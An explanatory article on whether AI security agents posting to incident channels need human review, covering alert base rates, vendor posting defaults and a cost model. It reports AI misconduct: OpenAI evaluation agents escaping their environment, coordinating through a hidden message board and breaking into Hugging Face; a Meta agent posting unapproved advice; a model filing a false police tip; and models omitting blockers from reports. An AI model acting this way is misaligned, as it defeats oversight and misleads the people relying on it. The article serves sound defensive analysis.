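# Human oversight of AI security agents that post directly into incident channels

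## What a security agent posts, and where

A security agent is an AI model with tools for searching logs and other records. It investigates a security alert over many steps and writes a report on what it found. Software vendors sell such agents, and some companies, including Slack, Anthropic and the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, have built their own. The report often goes into the chat channel where people are dealing with the alert. With direct posting, it appears there before any person has read it.

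### Alerts and the people who handle them

Most of the readers work in a security operations centre, the unit that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides a centre's staff into four tiers. Junior analysts in tier 1 sort incoming alerts. Tier 2 investigates the serious ones and repairs the damage, tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and takes on major incidents, and tier 4 manages the centre. The on-call responder is whoever is on duty and must react to alerts, and at night that person may be at home with a phone.

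An alert is an automatic notice that a recorded event has matched a detection rule, a written description of suspicious activity such as ten wrong passwords in a minute. During triage, the first look at an alert, the analyst either closes it or escalates it for deeper investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that wrongly escalating an alert and wrongly closing one have different consequences. A needless escalation uses up a colleague's time, while a closed alert may get no further review, so a real attack behind it can continue.

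Most alerts are harmless. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, attribute this to imperfect rules combined with the rarity of attacks. An invented example shows how much rarity matters. Suppose one login in 10,000 is an attack, and a rule catches every attack but also fires on one harmless login in a hundred, which is good by most standards. Out of 10,000 logins, the rule produces about 101 alerts, of which 100 are harmless.

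Real counts can be even more lopsided. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, covering 2018 to 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks. At least 27% recorded failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. In everyday use, "false positive" covers both benign triggers and mistakes by the rule, since both present a harmless event as a threat. The distinction still matters for agents, because dismissing a benign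 trigger requires knowledge of the organisation that may not be in the logs.

The supercomputing centre's proportions will not carry over to a company behind a firewall, because the centre keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers. They also describe raw alerts. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and filters cases through two automatic stages before people review them. Among the cases that reach human review, it reports 34% true positives, 17% real but non-malicious events (mostly the company's own security testers) and 49% false positives. An agent that reads raw alerts will mostly explain why nothing is wrong, while one placed behind good filters will see real threats every day. Alert volumes also vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation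 and nearly 1,000 for the largest, and notes other reports of well over 10,000. The model assumes 1,000 a day to represent a large enterprise.

When an alert looks serious, the team moves the discussion into an incident channel, a shared chat channel or thread for coordinating the response, usually in Slack or Microsoft Teams. RunReveal, a security software vendor, describes a routine in which the team gets a channel when an incident starts, and one analyst begins the work at a desk before another picks it up by phone. According to AWS (2025), its incident response service creates a dedicated Slack channel for each case, adds everyone on the case's watcher list, and copies comments and attachments between the channel and the case record. Besides the analysts, readers can therefore include the engineers who run the affected system, a manager, sometimes a lawyer, and people who join late and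 need to catch up. Datadog, a monitoring company, has an AI feature that helps latecomers by automatically posting a summary when someone joins an incident channel.

### One login, from rule to reader

In an invented example, the account of Marta, who runs payroll in Leeds, signs in from Lisbon at 02:10 on a Wednesday. A detection rule compares each sign-in with the countries the account has used in the past 90 days. Portugal is not among them, so the rule raises a high-severity alert.

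By then, people have already written the rule and decided that the agent should take alerts from it. In Datadog's security agent, *Bits Security Analyst*, a team can switch investigation on or off for each rule and set a minimum severity.

The agent starts by pulling Marta's sign-ins for the last three months, the device's identifier, the result of the second-factor check and the owner of the network address. Then it looks at what the account did after signing in, because a thief would probably set up mail forwarding or start downloading files. A person could direct the search at this stage. AWS's security agent, for instance, asks clarifying questions before it gathers evidence, such as whether someone has already replaced a leaked credential. But there is usually little time to intervene. Google's agent takes an average of 60 seconds to investigate, after a default wait of five minutes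 for late-arriving records, according to *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*.

The agent then drafts its report. It lists findings that are each supported by a search: the account signed in from Lisbon on Marta's usual laptop and passed the second-factor check, the IP address belongs to a hotel, and nothing unusual followed. The draft then gives a verdict, "expected behaviour, business travel", and recommends closing the alert. But the agent did not check a calendar or run any other search to confirm the business travel, and it recognised the laptop by a browser cookie that a thief could have copied.

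An approval step could come before the draft reaches the channel, with a person who accepts, changes or rejects the text. Software or a second model could also check the draft automatically at that point. Marta's case has neither kind of check. The posting service, which runs outside the model and holds the credential for the chat system, publishes the draft in the thread under the alert at 02:17.

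The on-call responder's phone buzzes. She can open the searches to see what the agent looked at, call Marta, or accept the verdict, close the alert and go back to sleep. If the verdict had been "malicious", she would have had to decide whether to end Marta's sessions and reset the password.

A person can intervene when choosing which alerts the agent handles, while the agent is searching, before it posts, when reading the post, and before anyone changes a system. Direct posting removes only the check before posting, but it also affects the check by readers, because by then the whole channel may have seen a mistaken claim and someone may already be acting on it.

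### What readers do with a post

Some posts only add context, such as "This account last signed in from Leeds at 17:40." The responder still makes the judgment. A wrong post can mislead her badly, but she can rerun the search and weigh the post against other evidence.

Responders use the agent's verdict to decide whether to keep looking. If the agent wrongly calls Marta's login malicious, people get out of bed, investigate and find the error themselves. Wrongly calling the login expected is riskier, because responders miss a threat and may see no sign of it until the thief does something conspicuous.

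When an agent recommends an action, the reader's next step is to carry it out, so the damage from a bad recommendation depends on the action. If someone resets Marta's password for no reason, she loses a morning. Datadog's agent also suggests suppressing a detection rule for events with particular attributes, and accepting a bad suggestion of this kind hides future alerts too.

Status updates go to a wider audience, most of whom cannot check them. In an AWS product demonstration, an operations agent uses a dedicated Slack incident channel and updates stakeholders in real time. A head of customer support who reads "no customer data affected" has no logs to check, and she has good reason to repeat the statement to customers. If the statement is wrong, the correction has to reach everyone who heard it from her, and most of them are not in the channel.

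A single message often serves several of these purposes. Microsoft advertises that its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services, sends summaries that combine root cause, impact and recommended action. If a team wants a person to see every recommendation before it is posted but would let context through unread, it has to split such a message to apply that policy.

### Posting, acting and answering

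A post doesn't change Marta's account. Ending her session is an action on a system, which is what people usually worry about with autonomous agents. AWS limits its security agent to gathering and summarising evidence, and people decide on containment, such as ending a session.

Closing an alert falls between the two. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent writes an explanation of its verdict into the incident record, then resolves the alerts it judges false and leaves the true ones open for an analyst. Resolving an alert doesn't lock anyone out, but it does take the alert off the list of open work, as would happen if a responder read a "false positive" verdict in chat and believed it. An agent with no chat function can therefore have more effect on what people investigate than one that posts constantly. Panther, another security vendor, gives its agent tools to search logs and comment on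 alerts, and also to change the status of up to 100 alerts at once.

Posts also differ in what prompts them. RunReveal's agent answers in the incident channel when someone addresses it. The person who asked is there to read the answer and has a fair chance of noticing if it addresses a different question. When an alert or a schedule starts an agent, no such reader is waiting. Even when someone asks, they choose the subject and perhaps the destination, but the answer still reaches the channel before anyone has reviewed it. Panther's test for any workflow that involves a human is whether it stops until a person responds or continues while people watch. When an agent answers in a live channel, the workflow usually continues.

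### Panther's rules for posting, and other defaults

Panther's agent can post to Slack with or without an analyst's approval, depending on how the session began. Since version 1.122, it has been able to send Slack messages from within an investigation. An analyst types a plain-language instruction, for example to summarise an alert for the investigations channel. The agent drafts the message, shows it to the analyst, and sends it only after the analyst approves. When the agent runs from a scheduled prompt or as part of automatic triage, it sends the message without approval. A separate feature, AI alert triage sync, automatically posts the agent's triage summaries as comments in the alert's Slack thread.

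Whether a post needs a person's approval depends on the type of session, not the content of the message. Panther says its agent can post messages such as alert summaries, threat-hunt findings, daily briefings and escalation notices. A line of context that an analyst requests waits for someone to click to approve it, while an escalation notice from an unattended run is posted immediately. This design is sensible because someone is there to click in the first case, but it does not take into account how much harm an error in each message would do.

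The agent can post to a channel only if the organisation has set up Panther's Slack bot, the bot is a member of that channel, and the role of either the user or a designated "AI Run As" user includes the Send Notifications permission. An organisation can therefore block posts to a channel by keeping the bot out, though inviting it takes only a single Slack command. Messages appear under the bot's name, with a "View in Panther AI" button that links to the conversation that produced them. That button would be the quickest way for Marta's responder to find out that nobody had checked a calendar.

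Panther can also reach Slack through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to outside tools. According to Panther, each analyst signs in individually, chooses which tools the agent may use, and can require approval before any action. The bot's interactive sessions, by contrast, always require approval.

The Azure SRE Agent instead posts to Teams as the Microsoft user who signed in to set up the connection. By default, a footer names the agent, gives the time, and links to the investigation if the message came from a conversation in the agent's portal. If an administrator turns off the footer, the message appears under a colleague's name, and nothing in the standard layout shows that the agent wrote it. Microsoft advises having the agent send notifications only when someone asks, but teams can also configure automatic ones for scheduled tasks and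 incident response plans.

Datadog comes closer to making direct posting the default. Once a customer switches its security agent on, the agent investigates alerts from all eligible rules above medium severity without further instruction and marks each one benign or suspicious. If the customer already sends new alerts to Slack, the agent automatically replies to those notifications with its verdict and a link to the full investigation. The verdict therefore appears in the thread people are watching because of a notification setting that may be older than the agent. Datadog's separate agent for operations faults also posts its findings wherever an alarm's existing notifications go.

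AWS's DevOps Agent, also an operations product, posts only to channels that an administrator has connected. According to AWS's *Slack setup*, this involves authorising the app and entering the channel's identifier. The agent can then post key findings, root causes and mitigation plans there. Users can't chat with the agent from Slack until someone enables that feature, which works only in private channels. When the agent classifies a new incident as part of an investigation already under way, it merges the two and, according to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, posts its reasoning to the Slack channel. A person who disagrees can separate them manually. In the app's Slack listing, AWS warns that the output may be inaccurate or incomplete and tells users to verify it before acting.

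Google's agent also investigates alerts by default for customers who have opted in. Its verdict appears beside the alert in Google's console and in the case summary, with a confidence level and the steps of the investigation. The first people to see it are therefore those who went there to work on the alert.

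## Deciding whether an agent may post without review

If an agent posts directly, the team gets its reports sooner and with less work, but incorrect reports reach readers too. An approval step catches some errors but delays every report. The better choice depends on who is awake, what the message contains and what readers will do with it, so it can differ between two messages from the same agent.

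### What a team gains from direct posting

Speed matters most when no analyst is on shift. The agent in the invented example posted its report on Marta's login at 02:17, seven minutes after the sign-in. If the team had required approval from an analyst whose shift starts at 08:00, the report would have reached the channel almost six hours later, giving a thief time to set up mail forwarding and read the payroll. The team could make the on-call responder the approver instead, but she would have to wake up and read the draft. By then she would know everything in it, so her approval would protect only the other people in the channel.

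Direct posting also removes a limit on how many alerts a team can cover. The nine people at the US supercomputing centre faced at least 24,000 alerts a day. If an agent investigated them all and a person took two minutes to approve each report, one person could approve 240 reports in an eight-hour shift, and the centre would need at least 100 approvers. Some agents investigate without any request from a person. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that runs continuously across the incidents in Microsoft's security product, looking for threats that the existing alerts missed. Nobody is waiting for such a report, so a team that wants approval has to assign someone to review it.

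The coverage argument only weakly supports direct posting, because an agent can investigate every alert and save its reports in a console without putting any of them in a channel. At 24,000 posts a day, the channel would be useless. Direct posting helps with the few reports that someone should read soon, because they don't have to wait in a review queue.

When an agent posts without review, all responders get the same account at the same time. If the draft goes to an approver first, only she has it until she releases it, and her colleagues may spend that time rerunning the agent's searches. The benefit of posting directly depends on the account being right, because everyone starts from the same mistake if it is wrong.

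An agent's posts are less worrying than its actions because a message changes no system itself, and the team can correct a wrong one with another message. But responders do change systems because of what they read. This weakens the case for letting agents post without asking, just as they already search logs, and requiring approval only for containment.

### The Hugging Face weekend

An intrusion in July 2026 shows how much time a team can lose between an automated warning and a person's response. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to steal the answers to the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28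 on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. All times for the incident are in UTC.

The agents spent the first two days mostly outside Hugging Face, escaping from OpenAI's environment and scouting. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI puts the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday, and an agent's first command there at 16:07. The technology firm noze gives the next steps in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). At 19:53 the agents took full control of one machine, and at 22:43 they used a stolen credential to become administrators of several clusters (groups of servers managed together). On Sunday they worked through the internal network and reached the source code. They last acted at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. This was 46 hours after the first command and almost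 58 hours after the first leak.

Hugging Face's own AI detected the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security records, and the correlation of those signals flagged the compromise. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for a security firm, Hatagale (2026) works through the timeline in the company's more detailed second document, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hatagale concludes that the system detected the attack but failed to escalate it, neither raising the alert's criticality nor paging the on-call team. noze reads the timeline differently and writes that nothing connected the separate signals while the attack was running. The company's disclosure fits Hatagale's version better, but Hatagale and noze agree that the alert's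 criticality stayed too low.

None of these three accounts gives the time of the first alert or of the first human response. We know only that the security team had acted by 14:14 on Monday. If the alert came after the first leak, the delay between the alert and the response was under 58 hours.

An unreviewed post would have shortened that delay only if someone had been reading the channel on a Saturday, because the message alone would not have alerted anyone. Hugging Face therefore changed its alarms so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A team can do this and still require approval for the written report. It can even page the on-call responder to approve the draft, so that the approval request also serves as the warning. The intruder had 46 hours, so a fifteen-minute review would have made little difference. The intrusion is therefore strong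 evidence against letting reports wait in a queue without alerting anyone, but only weak evidence against having a person read them first.

After the attack, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. This took hours, rather than the days it would have expected to need. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to a model on its own servers. A team that relies on an agent overnight should find out beforehand what appears in the channel when the model refuses a request.

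The forensic work also shows how an early report can mislead even when each line in it is true. The attackers had scrambled much of their data, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets. If an agent had posted the results of such a scan as the list of stolen credentials, responders would have replaced a quarter of them and left the rest working. An approver might have asked how the agent had searched, or might have accepted the list without asking.

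### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's side of the incident tests the argument for a shared view. The agents under evaluation could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and in May they started leaving notes there for one another. By 26 May they had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

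The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused a complete Artifactory outage. Responders discovered that someone had taken Artifactory over with administrator rights, so they took it offline and built a new one. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know that the message board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight, and they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face three days later.

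If a security agent had posted the May observation in a channel that those leaders read, they might have handled July differently, or they might have scrolled past the post. The June alert is harder to reconcile with the case for shared visibility, because the people on call had the central facts and still decided that the run could continue. Readers can learn about something from a post and still not see why it matters.

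OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' reasoning and actions, should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed proof that the scan was harmless to let the run continue.

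The company's response on Sunday, 19 July, gives a better idea of how much a delay of minutes can matter. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual use of Artifactory's accounts, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Before then, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of credentials (14:43) and broke out of a container to take over its host machine (15:59). Responders only later connected the alert with the evaluation. A security agent can make that kind of connection in a minute or two, which could have saved most of those five and a half hours. But even if an approver had taken fifteen minutes to review the report, it would have appeared by about 12:20, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, so the important thing was to have an approver available on a Sunday.

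### What a wrong post can cost

At Meta, a wrong post by an AI agent led to a serious security incident in March 2026. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent replied on the forum with its advice without the engineer's approval, The Information reported, citing internal messages and an incident report. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could open systems holding sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled and that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

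This was a general technical agent, not a security agent, and a discussion forum is calmer than an incident channel. The case is still directly relevant to the claim that messages are safe because they don't change any system. By these accounts, the agent only wrote a reply, and a person made the change that exposed the data. The post was labeled as AI-generated, which may make some readers more careful but didn't stop this person from making the change.

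Approval would have taken Meta very little time, since the engineer had just asked for the analysis and could have read it before the agent posted it. It's less clear that the engineer would have spotted the mistake, because people often ask agents questions they can't answer themselves. An approver can only catch errors she can recognise, and recognising them in security work may mean rerunning a search.

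Responders are in some ways better protected than the Meta employee because they have access to logs and are habitually suspicious. But they also work under time pressure, and a post that recommends resetting a password or blocking an address gives them something to do immediately.

A wrong post can do damage even if nobody follows its advice, because people tend to adjust too little from the first explanation they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. If Marta's responder starts from "business travel", she will probably look for a hotel booking, find one and stop investigating. If she starts from the alert alone, she might ask whether a thief could have copied the browser cookie. An approval step only partly protects against this, because the approver reads the agent's explanation first and can be anchored by it too, but colleagues can still form their own views while the post awaits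 approval.

Wrong posts also waste the time of everyone who reads them. In a hypothetical channel with 12 members, an agent posts 100 reports a day, 5 of them wrong. If each member spends two minutes on each wrong report, the team loses two hours a day. A single approver working at the same speed would spend ten minutes on the five wrong drafts but more than three hours on all 100, so approval saves no time overall in this example. But members also have to read the 95 correct posts, and people who get too many messages mute the channel. Once they do, direct posts no longer reach them quickly.

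A post can do harm even when every finding in it is correct. An agent that quotes a log line as evidence can paste a working password into the channel. The agent logs that Hugging Face analysed contained many live credentials, and the company considered it an advantage that none of them left its environment. Deleting a post removes only one copy, because phones may already have shown the message in a notification and a service like AWS's will have copied the password into the case record.

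An attacker with a stolen access token for a messaging platform may be able to follow an incident channel and learn what the defenders have found. OpenAI reports that on 11 and 12 July the agents stole several kinds of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and confirmed that the tokens worked. It does not report that the agents read the responders' conversations. A person who suspects that an intruder is reading the channel will move the discussion to another system, but a posting service will keep publishing to the channel in its settings.

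An agent's report can accuse a person of something the logs don't show. For example, it might say "Marta exported the payroll file at 02:12" when the logs show only that Marta's account exported it. An approver can change "Marta" to "Marta's account" before the report is posted. Without that change, an engineer, a manager and perhaps a lawyer will read that their colleague took the payroll data, and they will remember it even after a correction.

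In July 2026, an AI model that was not doing security work made a false statement to the police. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's explanation that the instructions forbade logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions but did not rule out sending forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had considered what the model might do to a website but overlooked what it might tell the people who run it.

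The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police harmed nobody, because the police site marked it as spam and investigators never received it. But Anthropic didn't notice the submission for ten weeks. It found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). It then ended the test and added a validation step for future ones. The police called the delay unacceptable. An incident channel rarely has a spam filter for its own bot, so people would see a false report there, but they could notice the error the same day.

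### A rule for comparing the two choices

A team can weigh these gains and costs by estimating what an average post costs with and without review. Without review, the expected loss from errors is the chance that the report is wrong, times the chance that someone acts on it, times the harm if they do. Review removes the share of that loss that the reviewer catches. In exchange, the team pays for the reviewer's time, and in a real emergency it also pays for the delay. Review therefore pays when:

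chance of error × chance someone acts on it × harm × share of errors the reviewer catches

is greater than

chance of a real emergency × minutes of delay × cost per minute + reviewer's time.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of reports are wrong, that someone acts on a wrong report 10% of the time, and that the average harm is then $20,000. The expected loss is $100 per report, so a reviewer who catches 70% of errors saves $70. Suppose also that 2% of reports concern a real emergency, that review takes 15 minutes, and that each minute of delay in an emergency costs $200. The delay then costs an average of $60 per report, and the reviewer's time costs another $5. Review saves $5 more per report than it costs, so it is narrowly worthwhile.

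At night the approver needs 60 minutes to wake up, log in and read. Review still saves $70, but its cost rises to $245, so direct posting is clearly better. Each extra minute of delay adds $4 to the cost, and review breaks even at a delay of just over 16 minutes.

The daytime result is too close to rely on. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors instead of 70%, the saving falls to $60 and direct posting becomes the better choice. The same happens if the agent's error rate is 4% instead of 5%, which lowers the saving to $56. A team that hasn't measured its agent's errors cannot tell 4% from 5%, and reviewers who see mostly correct drafts may catch fewer mistakes over time. The rule is more useful when one side is several times larger than the other.

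| Invented situation | Loss that review prevents | Cost of delay and review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, 15-minute delay | $70 | $65 | Review, narrowly |
| Night, 60-minute delay | $70 | $245 | Direct posting |
| An analyst asked for the message and approves it in 1 minute | $70 | $9 | Review |
| Weekday line of context: 2% chance that someone acts, $5,000 harm | $3.50 | $65 | Direct posting |
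| Night, recommended action: 50% chance that someone acts | $350 | $245 | Review |

The third row resembles the Meta case, where the person who had asked was available. It also supports Panther's choice to require approval in interactive sessions. Waiting for approval can be worthwhile even at night if the post makes a recommendation that readers are likely to follow, but a line of context may not justify a 15-minute delay at midday.

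The costs and benefits of review also differ greatly between verdicts, which averages obscure. Suppose the agent is right 30% of the time when it calls an alert malicious. Each wrong warning costs responders $100 in wasted work, so a reviewer who catches 70% of them saves $49 per report. But a 15-minute delay for review costs $900 per report on average, because so many of these reports concern real attacks. The team should let the agent post these reports immediately and should also have someone paged.

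A verdict of "harmless" needs review more than a warning does. Suppose that one in 200 of these verdicts is wrong, that readers stop investigating in 80% of those cases, and that a missed attack costs $200,000. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors then saves $560 per report on average. Delay does almost no harm, because the alert stays open until someone approves the dismissal. With these figures, a team should let the agent post warnings immediately and hold "harmless" verdicts for review, although many people's instinct would be to do the opposite.

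Most of an agent's reports dismiss alerts, and a team that gets thousands of alerts a day doesn't have enough people to review every dismissal. The team can keep unreviewed dismissals out of the channel so that nobody stands down because of one, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the open alerts. For low-risk detection rules, the team may have to accept some unreviewed dismissals and the threats they miss.

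### What the rule leaves out

An agent may well make more mistakes during a real attack than on an ordinary day, and the rule doesn't account for this. Attackers do unfamiliar things, and some try to mislead investigators. When Hugging Face analysed its intrusion, it had to separate genuine damage from decoy activity. An agent with a 5% error rate across all alerts could be wrong about 4% of routine logins and 40% of serious intrusions, where readers most need accurate reports.

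A single figure for harm can also mislead. An average of $20,000 could mean that every wrong post someone acts on costs about that much, or that 99 in 100 cost nothing and one costs $2 million. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, but a small company that could not survive a $2 million loss has reason to pay for more review than the rule suggests.

The harm per minute of delay is easy to overestimate, because approval holds back only the agent's report, while the original alert is already visible. The estimate should count only what the report adds to the alert. If the alert has already woken the responder and she is looking at the same logs, holding the report for 15 minutes may do very little harm. If the alert is rated low criticality, as Hugging Face's was, the agent's report may be the only thing that would wake someone, and the full harm per minute applies.

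Some harms can't be sensibly quantified. A team can estimate the cost of Marta's lost morning, but not the harm to her when colleagues read that she stole the payroll. Exposed passwords also fit the formula badly, because the harm starts when the message appears, whether or not any reader acts on it. For messages that name a person or quote raw logs, a team may prefer a fixed requirement to a calculation. It can hold the message until somebody has read it, and page the on-call responder with a notice that says only that a serious report is waiting.

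## Measuring how often the agent's reports are wrong

A difference of one percentage point in the agent's error rate can determine whether review or direct posting is the better choice, so a team has to count its own agent's errors. It needs separate error rates for missed attacks and needless warnings, because a missed attack does far more harm.

### What to count

False positives are the easiest errors to count, because responders investigate the alarm, find nothing and usually complain. They rarely discover missed threats this way, so a team that counts only the errors people notice will leave out most missed threats.

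A report can also reach the right verdict with wrong findings. Suppose Marta really was in Lisbon on business, but the system skipped the second-factor check because it remembered her laptop. The agent wrote that she had passed the check. The verdict, "expected behaviour", is still correct, but the responder believes that a second factor protects the payroll account and may rely on that when the next odd sign-in appears. To catch such errors, evaluators have to check each finding against the logs. Slack, for instance, has published scores for 170,000 findings.

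Because a report contains many findings, even a good model often gets at least one of them wrong. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts, with 229 questions such as which address had scanned the network. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 82% of each incident's questions correctly, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Some mistakes also led to later ones, as when a model failed to extract a malicious PDF from a network recording and so couldn't analyse it in later questions.

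Evaluators should count wrong answers separately from missing ones. If an agent writes "could not determine the source", the reader knows she has to look for herself, but a confident wrong answer sends her to the wrong machine. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 11% of the questions wrongly and gave up or ran out of turns on another 7%. The older o3-mini answered 58% wrongly and gave up on fewer than 1%.

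Severity errors also need a separate count, because an agent can correctly identify a port scan and then call it critical, which wakes people for something that could have waited until morning. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) scores the two judgments separately. Its system chose the right risk level 94.2% of the time and the right threat type 93.7% of the time. A team deciding whether to let an agent post directly also needs to know whether the remaining severity errors are too high or too low, since calling a critical alert "low" does far more harm than calling a medium alert "high".

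### Obstacles missing from the report

Omissions are the hardest errors to see. Suppose the mail server's log was unavailable when the agent investigated Marta's login. If the agent writes "nothing unusual followed the sign-in", the reader can't tell that it never checked the log that would have shown a thief forwarding her mail.

Recent models still leave such obstacles out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for two models introduced in November, has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's overview, as quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They performed much like it on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,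 OpenAI gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

OpenAI had already dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model had become less reliable when explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

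These were general tests, not security investigations, so they don't give an error rate for incident reports. But they do show that a newer model can be worse in this respect than the one it replaces. The Codex result also suggests a simple remedy, which a team can test by instructing its own agent to list every failed search and every log it couldn't open.

### Why an agent that is 95% accurate can raise mostly false alarms

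If 1% of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and the agent judges 95% of attacks and 95% of harmless events correctly, it will catch 9.5 of the 10 attacks on average. It will also raise false alarms for 5% of the 990 harmless events, or 49.5 of them. That makes about 59 alarms, so a responder who reads one has a 16% chance of facing a real attack, not 95%.

The dismissals look far better. The agent dismisses about 941 alerts, which include half an attack on average, so more than 99.9% of its dismissals are right. But this is mostly because attacks are so rare. An agent that dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for this agent, and would miss every attack.

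The share of alerts that are real attacks therefore matters as much as the agent's skill. The table shows what the same agent would do with 1,000 alerts from different sources.

| Share of alerts that are real attacks | Alarms raised | Share of alarms that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 59 | 16% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 140 | 68% | 5 |
| 34% | 356 | 91% | 17 |

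The top row uses the share of successful attacks among the supercomputing centre's raw alerts, and the bottom row uses the share of true positives among the cases that the ADR system passes to people. On raw alerts, the agent would fill the channel with false alarms. If good filters screened the alerts first, nearly all its warnings would be right, but it would miss 17 attacks in every 1,000 alerts. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what mix of alerts it was measured on.

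### Anthropic's 7%

In May 2026, Anthropic published figures for CLUE ("Claude Looks Up Evidence"), its internal system for triaging and investigating alerts. Before an analyst examines an alert, CLUE gathers context from sources such as Slack messages, internal documents and code, then assigns a verdict and a confidence score. About one in three alerts were false positives before Anthropic introduced CLUE's triage, and the rate has since fallen to 7%. Anthropic also estimates that the queries and other tool calls CLUE made in 30 days would have taken people 1,870 hours.

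Anthropic presents the 7% as a gain in how analysts spend their time, so it apparently covers only the alerts that CLUE passes on to them. If so, it leaves out any attack that CLUE wrongly dismisses. Suppose analysts used to receive 300 alerts, 200 real and 100 false. If CLUE dismisses 85 of the false alerts and nothing else, 15 of the remaining 215 are false, which is 7%. If it dismisses 88 false alerts and 40 real ones, 12 of the remaining 172 are false, which is also 7%, even though CLUE has missed a fifth of the attacks.

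The earlier rate may also describe a different mix of alerts, which would weaken the comparison. CLUE now examines low-confidence signals that nobody previously had time to check.

Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is "harder to quantify than speed". Its team reviews CLUE's verdicts and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would have missed, and how often the reverse happens. CLUE keeps a transcript of every investigation, so the team can at least see what the model examined before it dismissed an alert.

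### How many attacks agents missed in benchmarks

Researchers can measure missed threats in a benchmark because they know which alerts came from an attack. Tsegai and colleagues built one, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded logs that include a multi-stage attack. The agent receives one alert and must search the logs for evidence itself. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to the attack. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in five common agent designs, ranging from a few searches followed by an immediate decision to repeated rounds of self-checking.

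Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The simplest design did best, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. Its published scores imply about one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts and an overall accuracy of about 93%, so a team that looked only at accuracy or false positives would have thought it worked very well.

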